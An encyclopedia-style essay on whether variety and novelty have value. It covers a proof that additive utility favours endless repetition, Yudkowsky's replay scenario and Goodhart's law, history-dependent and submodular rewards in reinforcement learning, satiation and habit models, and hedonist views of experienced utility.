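# Variety and boredom as values that depend on the history of experience

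## Why maximising the best moment leads to endless repetition

The value of variety is a topic in ethics and decision theory that concerns whether a good life, or a good future for the world, has to contain different experiences, or whether one excellent experience repeated forever would be just as good. Many people feel that endless repetition would be bad, however good the experience. If they are right, the value of an experience depends partly on what came before it, so scoring each experience on its own misses part of its value. The subject draws on moral philosophy, the theory of choice over time, the psychology of boredom, and work on what a powerful artificial agent would do with an incomplete statement of human values.

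Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a version of this problem in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values and lacks only boredom, by which he means our wish not to do the same thing over and over. The mind controls everything within its reach and spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again".

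The mind has kept every other human value, so the experience it settles on is the best by all those standards, and may well contain love, beauty and hard thought rather than just crude pleasure. Anyone would be lucky to live through it once, so any problem lies in repeating it.

Yudkowsky uses "boredom" for two things that are better kept apart. One is boredom in the usual sense, the unpleasant feeling that one's present activity is no longer engaging. The other is a preference for novelty, which the mind in his story lacks. That mind could have the preference without ever feeling bored, just as someone who never feels hungry might still want to eat well.

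A *moment* is a short stretch of experience, described without reference to what came before it. For someone listening to music, the description includes how the music sounds, what she thinks, and whether she is rapt or restless. A *history* is the ordered sequence of moments up to a given time, or over a whole life. A *state* is the description of the present that someone uses to assign a score or make a decision, and it may leave out most of the history. *Additive value* is a rule that scores each moment by itself and adds up the scores.

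*Variety* is how much the moments in a collection differ from one another, whatever their order. *Novelty* is how much a moment differs from those that came before it. Suppose someone hears a Haydn quartet, then a Mozart quartet, and then goes on a mountain hike. The Haydn is new to them, while the Mozart differs only a little from what they have just heard. If they hear the Mozart first, it is the new one instead. The variety is the same either way because the collection is the same, but the novelty of each quartet depends on the order, so a theory about novelty has to take order into account.

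### The proof

Suppose that the value of a future is the sum of the scores u(x) of its moments, one moment to each period, and that the same moments are available in every period. Let x* be a moment with the highest score. Then for any sequence of n moments,

u(x₁) + u(x₂) + … + u(xₙ) ≤ n · u(x*),

because no term on the left is larger than u(x*). The right-hand side is the value of having x* every time, so no sequence beats it.

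The argument does not depend on what the moments contain or how anyone scored them. Suppose a concert scores 10 points, a conversation with a close friend 9 and a hike 8, and there are six periods to fill. Six concerts total 60 points, and two of each activity total 54. Six conversations also total 54, because the average score is 9 in both plans, so the sum gives no weight to variety. Even if a conversation scored 9.99, the best plan would still be six concerts.

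Discounting, which means counting later moments for less, does not break the pattern. A planner might discount out of impatience or because the future may end before those moments arrive. The planner multiplies each period's score by a weight, say 1 for the first period, 0.9 for the second and 0.81 for the third. The weight is the same whatever happens in the period, so the concert still has the highest score in every period and the planner keeps choosing it for ever. Discounting does make the total for an endless run of concerts finite (100 points at these weights), while the plain sum would grow without limit.

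Adding points for how surprising a moment feels can change which moment is repeated, but it does not stop the repetition. If the concert gains 1 point for surprise, the conversation 4 and the hike 2, their scores become 11, 13 and 10, and the best plan is now six conversations.

| Plan for six periods | Plain sum | Discounted by 10% a period | With points for feeling surprised |
|---|---|---|---|
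| Six concerts | 60 | 46.9 | 66 |
| Six conversations | 54 | 42.2 | 78 |
| Two concerts, two conversations, two hikes, in that order | 54 | 42.8 | 68 |

The repair fails because a feeling of surprise is part of a moment, and whatever is part of a moment can come round again along with the rest of it. Yudkowsky describes a mind in just this condition. It feels that it is meeting incredible novelty, and feels that it has made an important discovery, and neither is true. To tell whether a moment really is new, one has to compare it with the history, and the history is what an additive rule leaves out. (Scores that do depend on the history are possible, and escape the proof.)

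People usually enjoy the sixth concert in a row less than the first, but this does not refute the inequality. A sixth concert heard with flagging attention is a different moment from the first, with a lower score. Satiation, the fall in enjoyment of a thing as it is repeated, therefore gives even an additive planner, who only adds up scores, a reason to vary the *activities* in an ordinary human life. The planner would send the tired listener out for a hike, but only to keep the scores high. If some technology could make every concert as fresh as the first, the planner would drop the hikes and repeat the concert.

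### When the best plan is a mixture

The simplest exception to this result is a tie. If the concert and the conversation both score 10, any six of them total 60, whether they are mixed or all the same. An additive rule then permits variety but doesn't favour it.

Scarcity can force a mixture. If only two concerts are available, the best plan is two concerts and four conversations, for 56 points. The hike is still left out. In problems like this, rounding aside, a best plan needs no more kinds of moment than there are limits that constrain it. Here the limits are six periods and two concerts, and the plan has two kinds of moment. If there is only a single limit on resources, the best plan still repeats one moment, but it is the one with the highest score per unit of the scarce resource instead of the one with the highest score. Variety that comes from scarcity also disappears when the scarcity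 ends, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a rich future would be varied.

Some moments can't be repeated immediately. If the players need a period's rest after every performance, the best plan alternates concert and conversation, for 57 points, and keeps alternating over a longer stretch. More generally, where there are finitely many states and what one does now limits what one can do next, the best additive plan for a very long future spends nearly all its time repeating the loop with the highest average score, whether that loop takes a week or a century.

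Ignorance also leads to some variety for a while, because a planner who does not know the scores has to try things. If one trial of each option is enough to learn its score, the trials lower the total by three points compared with going straight to the concert, from 60 to 57 over six periods and from 10,000 to 9,997 over a thousand. The longer the future, the smaller the share of it spent exploring. Yudkowsky makes this point against people who expect any intelligent mind to share our dislike of repetition because the dislike is useful. He argues that most possible maximisers would explore only as much as is efficient and spend most of their time on the best thing found so far. On his account, the human desire for novelty for its own sake is a particular product of evolution.

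The proof also works for units longer than a moment, so it still applies if someone objects that we should score whole days or whole lives instead of minutes. If the value of a world is the sum of the values of its lives, and one kind of life scores highest for the resources it takes, the best world repeats that life again and again, however varied the life is within itself. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider such a world in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how easily a rich and peaceful future could fall short of what was possible. They describe a future that consists almost wholly of identical, fully optimised lives, and write that it could lose almost all its value if diversity of life matters morally.

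### A proxy pushed to its maximum

Goodhart's law offers one explanation of why additive scoring seems sensible despite leading to such strange results. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People now apply the law to any proxy, or measurable stand-in, that stops tracking what they actually want when someone tries to maximise it.

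Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the idea into four mechanisms with a simple model for each. A regulator has a goal G but cannot act on it directly, so it allows only those states of the world in which a proxy M reaches some threshold. In the mildest case, M is G plus random noise. Selecting for a high M then selects partly for noise, and G turns out lower than M would suggest. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a summary for general readers, gives an example from basketball. Height helps, but the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Selecting for the proxy still does some good in this mild case. A team picked for height alone would be disappointing, but better than one picked at random.

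Extremal Goodhart is a worse problem, in which the worlds where the proxy takes an extreme value differ in kind from the ordinary worlds where people saw the proxy and the goal go together. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen, and the replay scenario fits both fairly well.

In the first case, model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplified fit to limited data. An analyst might fit a straight line to a curve because the curvature is too small to notice over the observed range. Selection then moves the system out to where the curvature dominates. Suppose a concert is worth 10 points, less one point for every earlier concert. The true value of k concerts is 10k − k(k−1)/2, while the additive proxy is 10k. The two agree for one concert and differ only slightly for two, at 19 and 20, so a person who had never had more than two concerts in a row would have good reason to think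 the proxy accurate. For twenty concerts, the true value is 10 and the proxy gives 200.

In the second, a change of regime, the relation between proxy and goal changes at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can stand, so its readings no longer predict damage in the usual way. For experience, the boundary is the point at which satiation stops working. Below it, people tire of things, so a plan that maximises total enjoyment is also varied, and enjoyment is a decent guide even for someone who values variety for its own sake. An agent that can make every replay feel fresh has crossed the boundary. Enjoyment then rises while variety drops to nothing, and nothing in the earlier evidence would have indicated this.

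Yudkowsky draws a much larger conclusion from cases like this. He holds that value is *fragile*, meaning that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. He thinks there is more than one dimension of value whose loss alone would make the future worthless, though he does not claim this of every dimension. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarises the broad lesson people take from this work as the claim that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead to valueless or horrible places. (A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better.) The best argument he can find for this claim is extremal Goodhart. Within a small range of options, the true function and the slightly wrong one may rise and fall together, but extreme optimisation searches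 a far larger range, where the correlation breaks down. Learning that an outcome has the highest possible score on the wrong function then gives you no information about its true value, so you should expect it to be worth about as much as a random arrangement of matter, which for most of us is very little.

Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, and he is right, because it needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down and he doesn't give one. He also credits Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, with pointing out that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special. Besides the replay, they are a mind that has the feelings of discovery and love without the discoveries or the lover, and a universe of discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Each removes a whole component of value. The examples therefore fall far short of showing that any small error would be as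 bad, though Yudkowsky suggests something like that elsewhere.

Carlsmith raises a further objection. The argument, as stated, applies to any difference in values, however small, so it applies between people as much as between people and machines. It implies that two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each have to regard the other's ideal universe as a waste. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better than that by one another's standards, and he looks to the human case for clues about how strong the effect is.

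The replay scenario is unusual in this debate because it does not depend on the loose step about random outcomes. The proof establishes exactly where the maximum of an additive score lies, and that maximum is a superb experience repeated many times, which is nothing like a random arrangement of matter. Concluding that such a future contains "almost nothing of worth" takes a further premise about how the parts of value combine. If variety were one good among several and the goods simply added up, a future without variety would lose that good and keep the others. For the loss to be total, variety has to act more like a factor in a product, where a single zero makes the whole product zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill propose a picture of this sort for the future in general. In such a picture, four factors that each stand at 80 per cent of their best level give only 41 per cent of the best total,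 and one factor at zero gives a total of zero. Whether variety behaves like that is a moral question, and neither Goodhart's law nor the proof bears on it.

They also cannot show that the replay is bad. Calling the sum of scores a proxy assumes that the person using it wants something else, and some people do not. Carlsmith reports that a decent number of humans, including several of his friends, endorse values on which endlessly repeating the best thing is fine. They might change their minds on reflection, as Yudkowsky might change his, but Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown that reflection would lead the two sides to agree. The sum may be his friends' actual goal, in which case a future that maximises it has gone well. The inequality establishes what an additive rule recommends. Someone who finds that recommendation intolerable has a reason to give up additive scoring, but someone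 more confident in additive scoring has an equally good reason to distrust the feeling that the billionth concert is worth less than the first.

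## How a utility function can depend on history

A simple alternative to additive scoring makes an activity worth less each time it is repeated. Suppose the same six periods can be filled with concerts at 10 points, conversations at 9 and hikes at 8, but each repeat halves an activity's worth. The first concert counts for 10, the second for 5 and the third for 2.5. Six concerts now total about 19.7 points instead of 60. Two of each activity total 10 + 5 + 9 + 4.5 + 8 + 4 = 40.5, and no plan scores higher, because those are the six largest values available.

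This differs from satiation because the second concert counts for 5 even if it feels exactly as good as the first. Whichever concert comes first gets the 10 and the other gets the 5, but the total of the six scores is the same in any order.

### The Markov property

A process has the Markov property if its present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. Similarly, a utility is Markovian if one can work out each period's score from the present state alone. Much of the work on non-Markovian utilities comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not had it yet. If the state records only the requests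 and deliveries of the present instant, the robot cannot distinguish the deliveries that earn a reward from those that don't, and it may learn to make coffee all the time or never.

Adding a state variable that records whether an order is open makes the reward Markovian, because it then depends only on the present state. The reward is still earned in the same way. Gaon and Brafman write that such an addition is always possible except in pathological cases. Whether a utility function is Markovian therefore depends on how the state is described.

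The halving rule works the same way. It is non-Markovian if the state contains only the present activity. If the state also contains the number of earlier concerts, conversations and hikes, then the next concert after c earlier ones is worth 10 × (½)^c, and the planner needs no other information. Moments still can't be scored by themselves, because the number of earlier concerts isn't part of the moment.

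A planner who treats each whole history as a separate state soon has too many states to consider. With three activities to choose from, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible histories after six periods and about 4 × 10²⁸ after sixty. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) identifies the same obstacle for history-dependent preferences in general, since the states are the histories and their dimension grows with time.

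A good summary can be much smaller than the history. The halving rule ignores order, so three counts are enough, with only 28 possible combinations after six periods and 1,891 after sixty. Gaon and Brafman's summary is a finite automaton, a device that switches among a fixed number of internal settings as events occur, like a turnstile switching between locked and unlocked. Their programs infer the automaton from past sequences that did and did not earn a reward, then add its current setting to the state.

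A record of fixed size can still allow endless repetition. Once the record is part of the state, the planner is again adding up scores, but for states instead of moments, so the earlier result about loops applies if there are finitely many states. For example, if the record holds only the previous activity and an immediate repeat counts for half, the best plan alternates concert and conversation for ever, at 9.5 points a period. A longer record may lengthen the loop but does not remove it. Under the halving rule, the counts keep growing, so the planner never returns to an earlier state and cannot settle into a loop of states.

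### Expected utility over whole histories

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, allows utility to depend on history. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising the average value of some utility function. The theory doesn't specify what the outcomes of the gambles are, so they can be whole histories, as they are in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022).

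Their four axioms are the usual ones. *Completeness* means that, given any two gambles, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if she prefers a first gamble to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third. *Independence* means that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. *Continuity* means that for any three gambles, ranked best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. None of these axioms requires the utility of a history to be a sum over its periods. The halving rule assigns a number to every history, and a person who ranks gambles by the average of that number satisfies all four.

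A preference for novelty need not violate the independence axiom, which applies to alternatives when only one of them will happen. If a coin decides between a concert and a hike, the person gets only one, and the one she misses can't make the other stale. A first concert can change the worth of a second, but the axiom doesn't rule this out, because both concerts happen.

What history dependence does give up is *additive separability over time*, the property that each period contributes its own amount to the total whatever the other periods contain. Bowling and colleagues make this exact. For any utility u over histories, they define the reward for a step t that follows a history h as the amount that the step adds:

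r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

Under the halving rule one concert has a utility of 10 and two have 15, so the reward for the second is 5. To compute it one needs to know h, and in general that means a complete memory of the past. A reward that depends on the latest step alone requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t at the front of two histories A and B. The difference between their utilities may then shrink, but only by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends on nothing but t:

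u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Preferences provably satisfy all five axioms exactly when the utility has the form u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is a discounted sum of scores.

The halving rule fails the fifth axiom. Suppose a concert is worth 10 and a hike is worth 8, so the concert is ahead by 2. If another concert comes before each, two concerts are worth 15 and a concert followed by a hike is worth 18, so the concert option is now behind by 3. Changing the difference from 2 to −3 requires a factor of −1.5, and the axiom does not allow negative factors. Any preference for novelty strong enough to reverse a ranking like this will fail the axiom for the same reason.

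Unlike transitivity, the fifth axiom doesn't seem to be a requirement of rationality. A planner can't change the past, but she has reason to consider an earlier concert because it makes the next one a repeat, which is a fact about the choice she faces now. She also doesn't have to keep revising her plans as time passes, because the same utility over whole histories ranks her remaining options at every stage. Bowling and colleagues present the axiom more modestly, as a condition for Markov rewards to exist.

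The four axioms do not favour variety either, since they equally allow a utility function that doubles the value of a concert with each repeat. They show only that someone who values novelty can be as consistent as someone who does not.

### Satiation, rest and habit

The halving rule has no place for recovery. A concert forty years after the last one counts for as little as a concert the following evening, and many people would want a rest to restore at least some of the worth. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Satiation in Discounted Utility*, provide a model in which it does. A person starts each period with a satiation level y, left over from earlier consumption. If she consumes an amount x, her utility for the period is

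v(y + x) − v(y),

where v is a curve that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. Someone who is already some way up the curve gains less from the next helping. She starts the following period with the level γ(y + x), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much satiation she retains. With γ at 0.5, every period of rest halves the level.

Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, work through a case in which half of a person's satiation carries over to the next period (γ = 0.5). A person who starts with no satiation and consumes one unit gets v(1). She begins the next period with a satiation level of y = 0.5, so a second unit gives v(1.5) − v(0.5). If v is the square root, the first unit is worth 1 and the second about 0.52. If she waits one period without consuming before the second unit, it is worth about 0.62, and if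 she waits two, about 0.71.

This makes spacing matter. Let each activity have its own satiation level, and multiply the results by 10, 9 and 8 as before.

| Plan for six periods | Additive rule | Worth halved at each repeat | Satiation with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six concerts | 60 | 19.7 | 32.5 |
| Two of each, in pairs (both concerts first, then both conversations, then both hikes) | 54 | 40.5 | 41.0 |
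| Two of each, in rotation (concert, conversation, hike, then the same again) | 54 | 40.5 | 46.1 |

Only the last column distinguishes the pairs from the rotation. The model in that column also behaves differently in the long run. Someone who goes to a concert every period settles at about 4.1 points a period, while someone who keeps rotating the three activities settles at about 6.2. The model therefore gives variety a higher score, but it applies no penalty for repeating the same three evenings in the same order indefinitely.

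The model also fixes a problem with the additive rule. Two slices of cake eaten a few seconds apart should be worth about the same as two slices eaten together, a property Baucells and Sarin call local substitution. But the discounted sum of separate scores gives v(1) + v(1) for slices eaten apart and v(2) for slices eaten together. If v is the square root function, these values are 2 and 1.41, so dividing the meal into more periods raises the value of the cake. In the satiation model, γ approaches 1 as the gap shrinks, so the second slice adds v(2) − v(1) and the total is v(2), the same as for slices eaten together. When the gaps are long, satiation fades between helpings and the model gives the same result as ordinary discounted utility.

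Past consumption can also raise the standard by which a person judges later consumption. In the model of habit formation that Baucells and Sarin take from Luc Wathieu, the utility of a period is v(x − r), where x is what she consumes in that period and r is the level she has become used to. Consumption below r counts as a loss. After each period, r moves part of the way towards x, to αx + (1 − α)r, with α between 0 and 1.

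Habit and satiation both lower the enjoyment of a second helping, but habit makes the person want it more, while satiation makes her want it less. Baucells and Sarin use α = 0.5, a square root for gains, and losses that weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. With these figures in the case above, a person with the habit who has had one unit gets 0.71 from a second and −1.59 from going without. The difference is 2.30, compared with 1 for the first unit. A satiated person gets 0.52 from a second unit and 0 from going without, a difference of only 0.52.

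Baucells and Sarin then compute the best plan over ten periods for someone choosing between a preferred good A and a lesser good B in each period. If neither good causes satiation or habit, she takes A every time, as the proof about additive scores requires. If A is habit-forming, she still takes A every time, and they compare her to a loyal customer of a coffee chain. If A causes satiation, she alternates between A and B, then takes A in the last two periods. If A causes satiation and is habit-forming, she alternates for six periods and takes A for the last four. The published version, *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation* (Baucells and Sarin, 2010), presents this as a trade-off between seeking variety and keeping acquired habits.

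These are models of enjoyment, so taken literally they do not conflict with additive value. A drug that reset the satiation level to zero after every concert would send an additive planner back to six concerts. To get a preference for novelty that survives the drug, one has to interpret y as a record of what has happened, whatever the person feels. The formula then marks down the second concert even for a listener who is completely fresh. (Whether erasing that record as well would restore the worth is a separate question.)

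### Submodular reward and the difficulty of planning

The halving rule belongs to a large family of utilities that mathematicians call *submodular*. Let F be a function that gives a value to every set of items. F is submodular if, whenever A is part of a larger set B and v is an item outside B,

F(A with v) − F(A) ≥ F(B with v) − F(B).

In words, an item adds at least as much to a smaller collection as to a larger one that contains it. For example, another concert adds 5 points to a history with one concert and 2.5 to a history with two.

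In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) study agents that try to maximise rewards that depend on their history. One of their examples is a drone that surveys gorilla nests. Its camera covers a patch of ground at each location, and ground it has already covered earns no further reward. The researchers pair each location the agent visits with a time, so the reward can depend on when the agent went there as well as where.

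Even approximating the best plan is provably hard. Unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, no algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible reward in every problem of this type. The guaranteed fraction must shrink as the best reward grows, roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of that reward. This holds even when chance plays no part. The proof starts from a known hard problem in which a traveller chooses a route of limited length through a network to maximize the total value of the places visited, where each place's value depends on which others are on the route.

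The difficulty comes from combining diminishing worth with limits on what can follow what. In the concert example, any activity is available in any period, so the planner can find the best plan by taking the largest remaining number each time. More generally, if F is submodular and never falls as items are added, picking a fixed number of items in this greedy way, with no restriction on which goes with which, always achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, or about 63 per cent. The traveller has no such guarantee, because a step towards the best nearby place may lead away from everything else. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and Prajapat and colleagues point out that many particular problems may still be manageable.

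A second result of theirs shows that an agent's utility can depend on history even when its decisions don't need to. If nothing is left to chance and the starting point is fixed, a policy based only on the present location and the time can do as well as one based on the entire history, because the whole plan can be worked out beforehand and written down as a timetable. The value of the fourth evening depends on the first three, but a person following the timetable need only check what it lists for the fourth. This no longer holds when chance is involved. If the orchestra may cancel, for example, she has to remember whether she has heard it.

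Their algorithm, SubPO, adapts a standard reinforcement learning method in which a program tries out its current policy many times and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In SubPO, the reward for each step is its marginal gain, the amount by which it raises F given everything earlier in that run. Prajapat and colleagues show that the 63 per cent guarantee can be achieved again for a class of nearly deterministic problems, in which each action almost always leads to its own destination. For general problems the guarantee is 1 − c, where the *curvature* c is the largest share of its stand-alone value that an item can lose.

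That second guarantee is weakest for the people who care most about repetition. Over six periods of the halving rule, the sixth concert loses 31/32 of its worth, so the guaranteed fraction is 1/32, or about 3 per cent, even though picking the largest numbers solves the problem. The guaranteed fraction would fall to zero if an exact repeat were worth nothing.

In simulations the algorithm did much better than that. Prajapat and colleagues compared it with a baseline that scored each location separately and added up the scores. The baseline drone got stuck over an area with many nests and kept collecting the same reward. In a driving task where the reward was the amount of track seen, the baseline car stayed near the start, while SubPO learned to drive round the circuit. A simulated four-legged robot stood still under the baseline and explored under SubPO. The baseline failed as follows from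 the repetition proof for an additive score, so these results illustrate the proof but give no independent reason to value variety. In the drone task, the version of SubPO without a memory matched the one with a memory and learned from fewer trials. In a building with two rooms, the version without a memory explored mainly one side and didn't find a timetable that covers both rooms, although one exists, while the version with a memory learned to visit both.

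Submodular rewards can't represent histories that are worth more than the sum of their parts. *Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024) adds *supermodular* rewards, in which an item is worth more the more one already has. In the paper's example of designing a molecule, certain atoms are valuable only in combination. A theme that returns at the end of a symphony may similarly gain from being a repetition. De Santi and colleagues note that any reward defined on sets can be split into a submodular part and a supermodular part. Their method solves a series of ordinary problems whose additive scores approximate the true reward around the current plan. Its guarantees again depend on curvature.

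Later work has mostly reduced the computation needed or extended the methods to more agents. In *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph*, Anand, Banerjee and Ali (2025) repeatedly discard states that add little to the ones they keep, removing about 65 per cent of the remaining states in each round, and report higher rewards than the baseline methods. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) plans for several agents with a shared reward, one agent at a time. Its method guarantees half of the best joint result when the agents know how their actions affect the world, and the paper also covers agents that have to learn this as they act. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) shows that the 1 − c guarantee can become vacuous when agents duplicate one another's work at the same moment,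 even if rewards simply add up over time. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a more general problem, in which both the reward and the next observation may depend on the entire history. None of this removes the original hardness result. A 2026 survey, *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, still describes the problem as hard to approximate in general, with constant-factor guarantees only under extra assumptions.

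### What a Markov reward cannot express

Because planning with histories takes so much computation, it would be convenient to get varied behaviour from a Markov reward instead. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that this is sometimes impossible. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take, and prove that each of these kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward captures.

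The simplest example in "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable (always left, always right, always up and always down), but no reward based only on the robot's position and move can make all four better than every other policy, because the position doesn't show which way the robot has been going. This task requires repetition rather than variety, but it also depends on the past.

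Another of their examples is closer to a preference for variety. There are two states and two actions, and the agent should choose each action in exactly one of the states. Suppose someone has Friday and Saturday free and wants one concert and one hike, in either order. Each activity can have any score for each day, as long as the two varied plans have the same total, M. The four scores then add up to 2M. The two repetitive plans, a concert on both days or a hike on both days, use the same four scores, so their totals also add up to 2M and at least one must reach M. No choice of scores therefore makes the varied plans better than both repetitive ones.

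Recording what happened on Friday solves the problem, because Saturday's score can then depend on it. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom, which the halving rule breaks. They also show that another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples requires a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so it has nothing to do with history.

A utility function can sometimes produce variety by depending on the date instead of on past experience. If a concert on Friday scores 10, a hike on Saturday scores 10, and everything else scores nothing, a person who follows these scores will have a varied weekend. But if the concert moves to Saturday and she hikes on Friday, she will hike again on Saturday and miss the concert, because the scores reward one particular varied plan rather than variety itself.

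Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient test for whether a task is expressible. They use a linear program to find a reward that ranks every acceptable policy above the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action, or to establish that no such reward exists. They ran the test on randomly chosen tasks in small environments, 200 for each setting. In nearly all settings some tasks were inexpressible. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though they suggest that this trend may not hold in general. They had excluded rewards that depend on history, partly because it is unclear whether a program could learn from them when the number of possible histories grows so fast.

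### Which moments count as the same

All these rules depend on a judgement about when one moment repeats another, which the mathematics does not supply. Suppose someone hears six different string quartets, three by Haydn and three by Mozart, and each would be worth 10 points on its own. Under the halving rule, the total is 19.7 points if every quartet counts as a repeat of those before it. If only quartets by the same composer count as repeats, each composer contributes 10 + 5 + 2.5 points and the total is 35. If only another performance of the same work counts as a repeat, the total is 60, the same as under the additive rule.

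A rule that penalises repeated experiences never applies if experiences are described so finely that no two in an ordinary life are exactly alike, and it penalises merely going on living if they are described so coarsely that all count as the same. A scale of similarity avoids having to class each experience as either new or a repeat. The gorilla survey has such a scale, since two locations overlap to the extent that the camera covers the same ground from both. The camera's view determines the overlap there, but for concerts someone would have to decide how much of the Mozart the Haydn had already covered, and different listeners would give different answers.

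How fast worth should fall is just as open a question, and the answer makes a large difference over a long future. If worth halves at every repeat, concerts can never contribute more than 20 points in total, and a life made up of the three activities can never exceed 20 + 18 + 16 = 54, even if it lasts forever. If the nth concert is worth 10/n instead, the total grows without limit, but slowly, reaching about 75 points after a thousand concerts. If each concert is worth one point less than the one before, the eleventh is worth nothing and the twelfth makes the life worse. The first concert is worth 10 under all three rules, and the second is worth 5 under the first two.

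Whether a repeated experience can regain its value makes the differences even larger. If a concert regains its full value after a long enough rest, a person with a modest number of favourite activities can rotate them forever without losing anything. If the value never returns, she needs a continuing supply of new things, and the value of an endless life depends on whether that supply exists.

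## The view that only moments have value

Hedonism is the view that only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only unpleasant ones are bad in themselves. A hedonist who also accepts additive value thinks that a second hour of happiness is worth as much as the first if it feels as good. On this view, repetition does harm only when it makes a later moment feel worse. Not every hedonist accepts additive value (the philosopher Ben Bramble thinks that repeats of the same pleasure add nothing to how good a life is), but there are good arguments for it.

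Two people at a concert could have exactly the same experience from the first note to the last, even though one of them heard the same programme forty years ago and has completely forgotten it. If repeats count for less, the concert did less for that person than for the other, which is hard to believe when neither could detect any difference.

Pain provides another argument against discounting repeated experiences. If the halving rule applied to migraines, six that would each count for −10 points on their own would total −19.7 instead of −60, and the sixth would count for only about a third of a point. Few people would tell a patient that her sixth migraine hardly matters because she has already had five like it. Someone could discount repeated pleasures and count repeated pains in full, but would then have to explain the difference.

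### When total happiness is a sum

Francis Edgeworth, a Victorian economist, imagined an instrument that would continuously record the height of a person's pleasure. The amount of happiness in a stretch of time would be the area under the curve. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, work out the conditions under which an area of this kind is the right measure. They call the height of the curve at each point *instant utility*, with zero for a feeling that is neither good nor bad, and they call the whole curve a *utility profile*. Three axioms connect a profile to its total utility:

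1. Adding a neutral stretch to a profile does not change its total.
2. Raising instant utility at any point never lowers the total.
3. If one profile follows another, replacing either of them with a profile that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

Given some technical assumptions, such as continuity, these axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks profiles by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never falls as u rises and equals zero when u is zero. The function v is needed because the axioms assume only that people can rank their feelings, so a rating of 8 may not be twice as good as a rating of 4. A fourth axiom removes the need for v. It requires that raising two profiles by the same constant for the same length of time never changes which is better, and the total is then simply the area under the curve. With or without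 the fourth axiom, the total depends only on how long the person spends at each level, and the order makes no difference.

The third axiom, the separability condition, rules out a preference for novelty. An earlier concert can't reverse the ranking of a concert and a hike under this axiom or under the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, which the halving rule breaks. Utility profiles also leave out novelty, because they record only how good each moment feels. If an evening of Haydn and an evening of Mozart both feel like a 10, the profile doesn't show whether the second evening was a repeat.

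Kahneman and colleagues agree that separability would be unreasonable for activities. Whether a strenuous walk or a book makes the better afternoon depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. They keep separability as an axiom but apply it to feelings, provided that the measure of each feeling already includes every effect of what came before. The tennis player's tired legs lower the score of the walk itself, so there is no reason to subtract more for the order of the activities.

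Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, considers separability perhaps the most philosophically problematic of the axioms. In his example, John plays football and then has a beer, at 6 and 7 points, for a total of 13. If John has the beer first, he enjoys it at 5 and plays on a full stomach at −3, for a total of 2. However, this shows only that the order of the events affects how John feels. The two schedules produce different feelings, so their totals can differ under the axiom. A counterexample would need the same two feelings, at 6 and 7, to be worth more in one order than in the other.

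Mitrouchev reports a case that Kahneman designed to test this. A man unexpectedly wins $500 and $10,000, one after the other, and then suddenly dies. He would enjoy the small prize more if it came first, so the order matters. But if all we know is that he had two pleasant experiences of given intensities just before his death, Kahneman sees no compelling reason to care which came first. Mitrouchev asks what the death adds to the argument. Presumably it prevents memories of the prizes from affecting later moments and so changing the sum.

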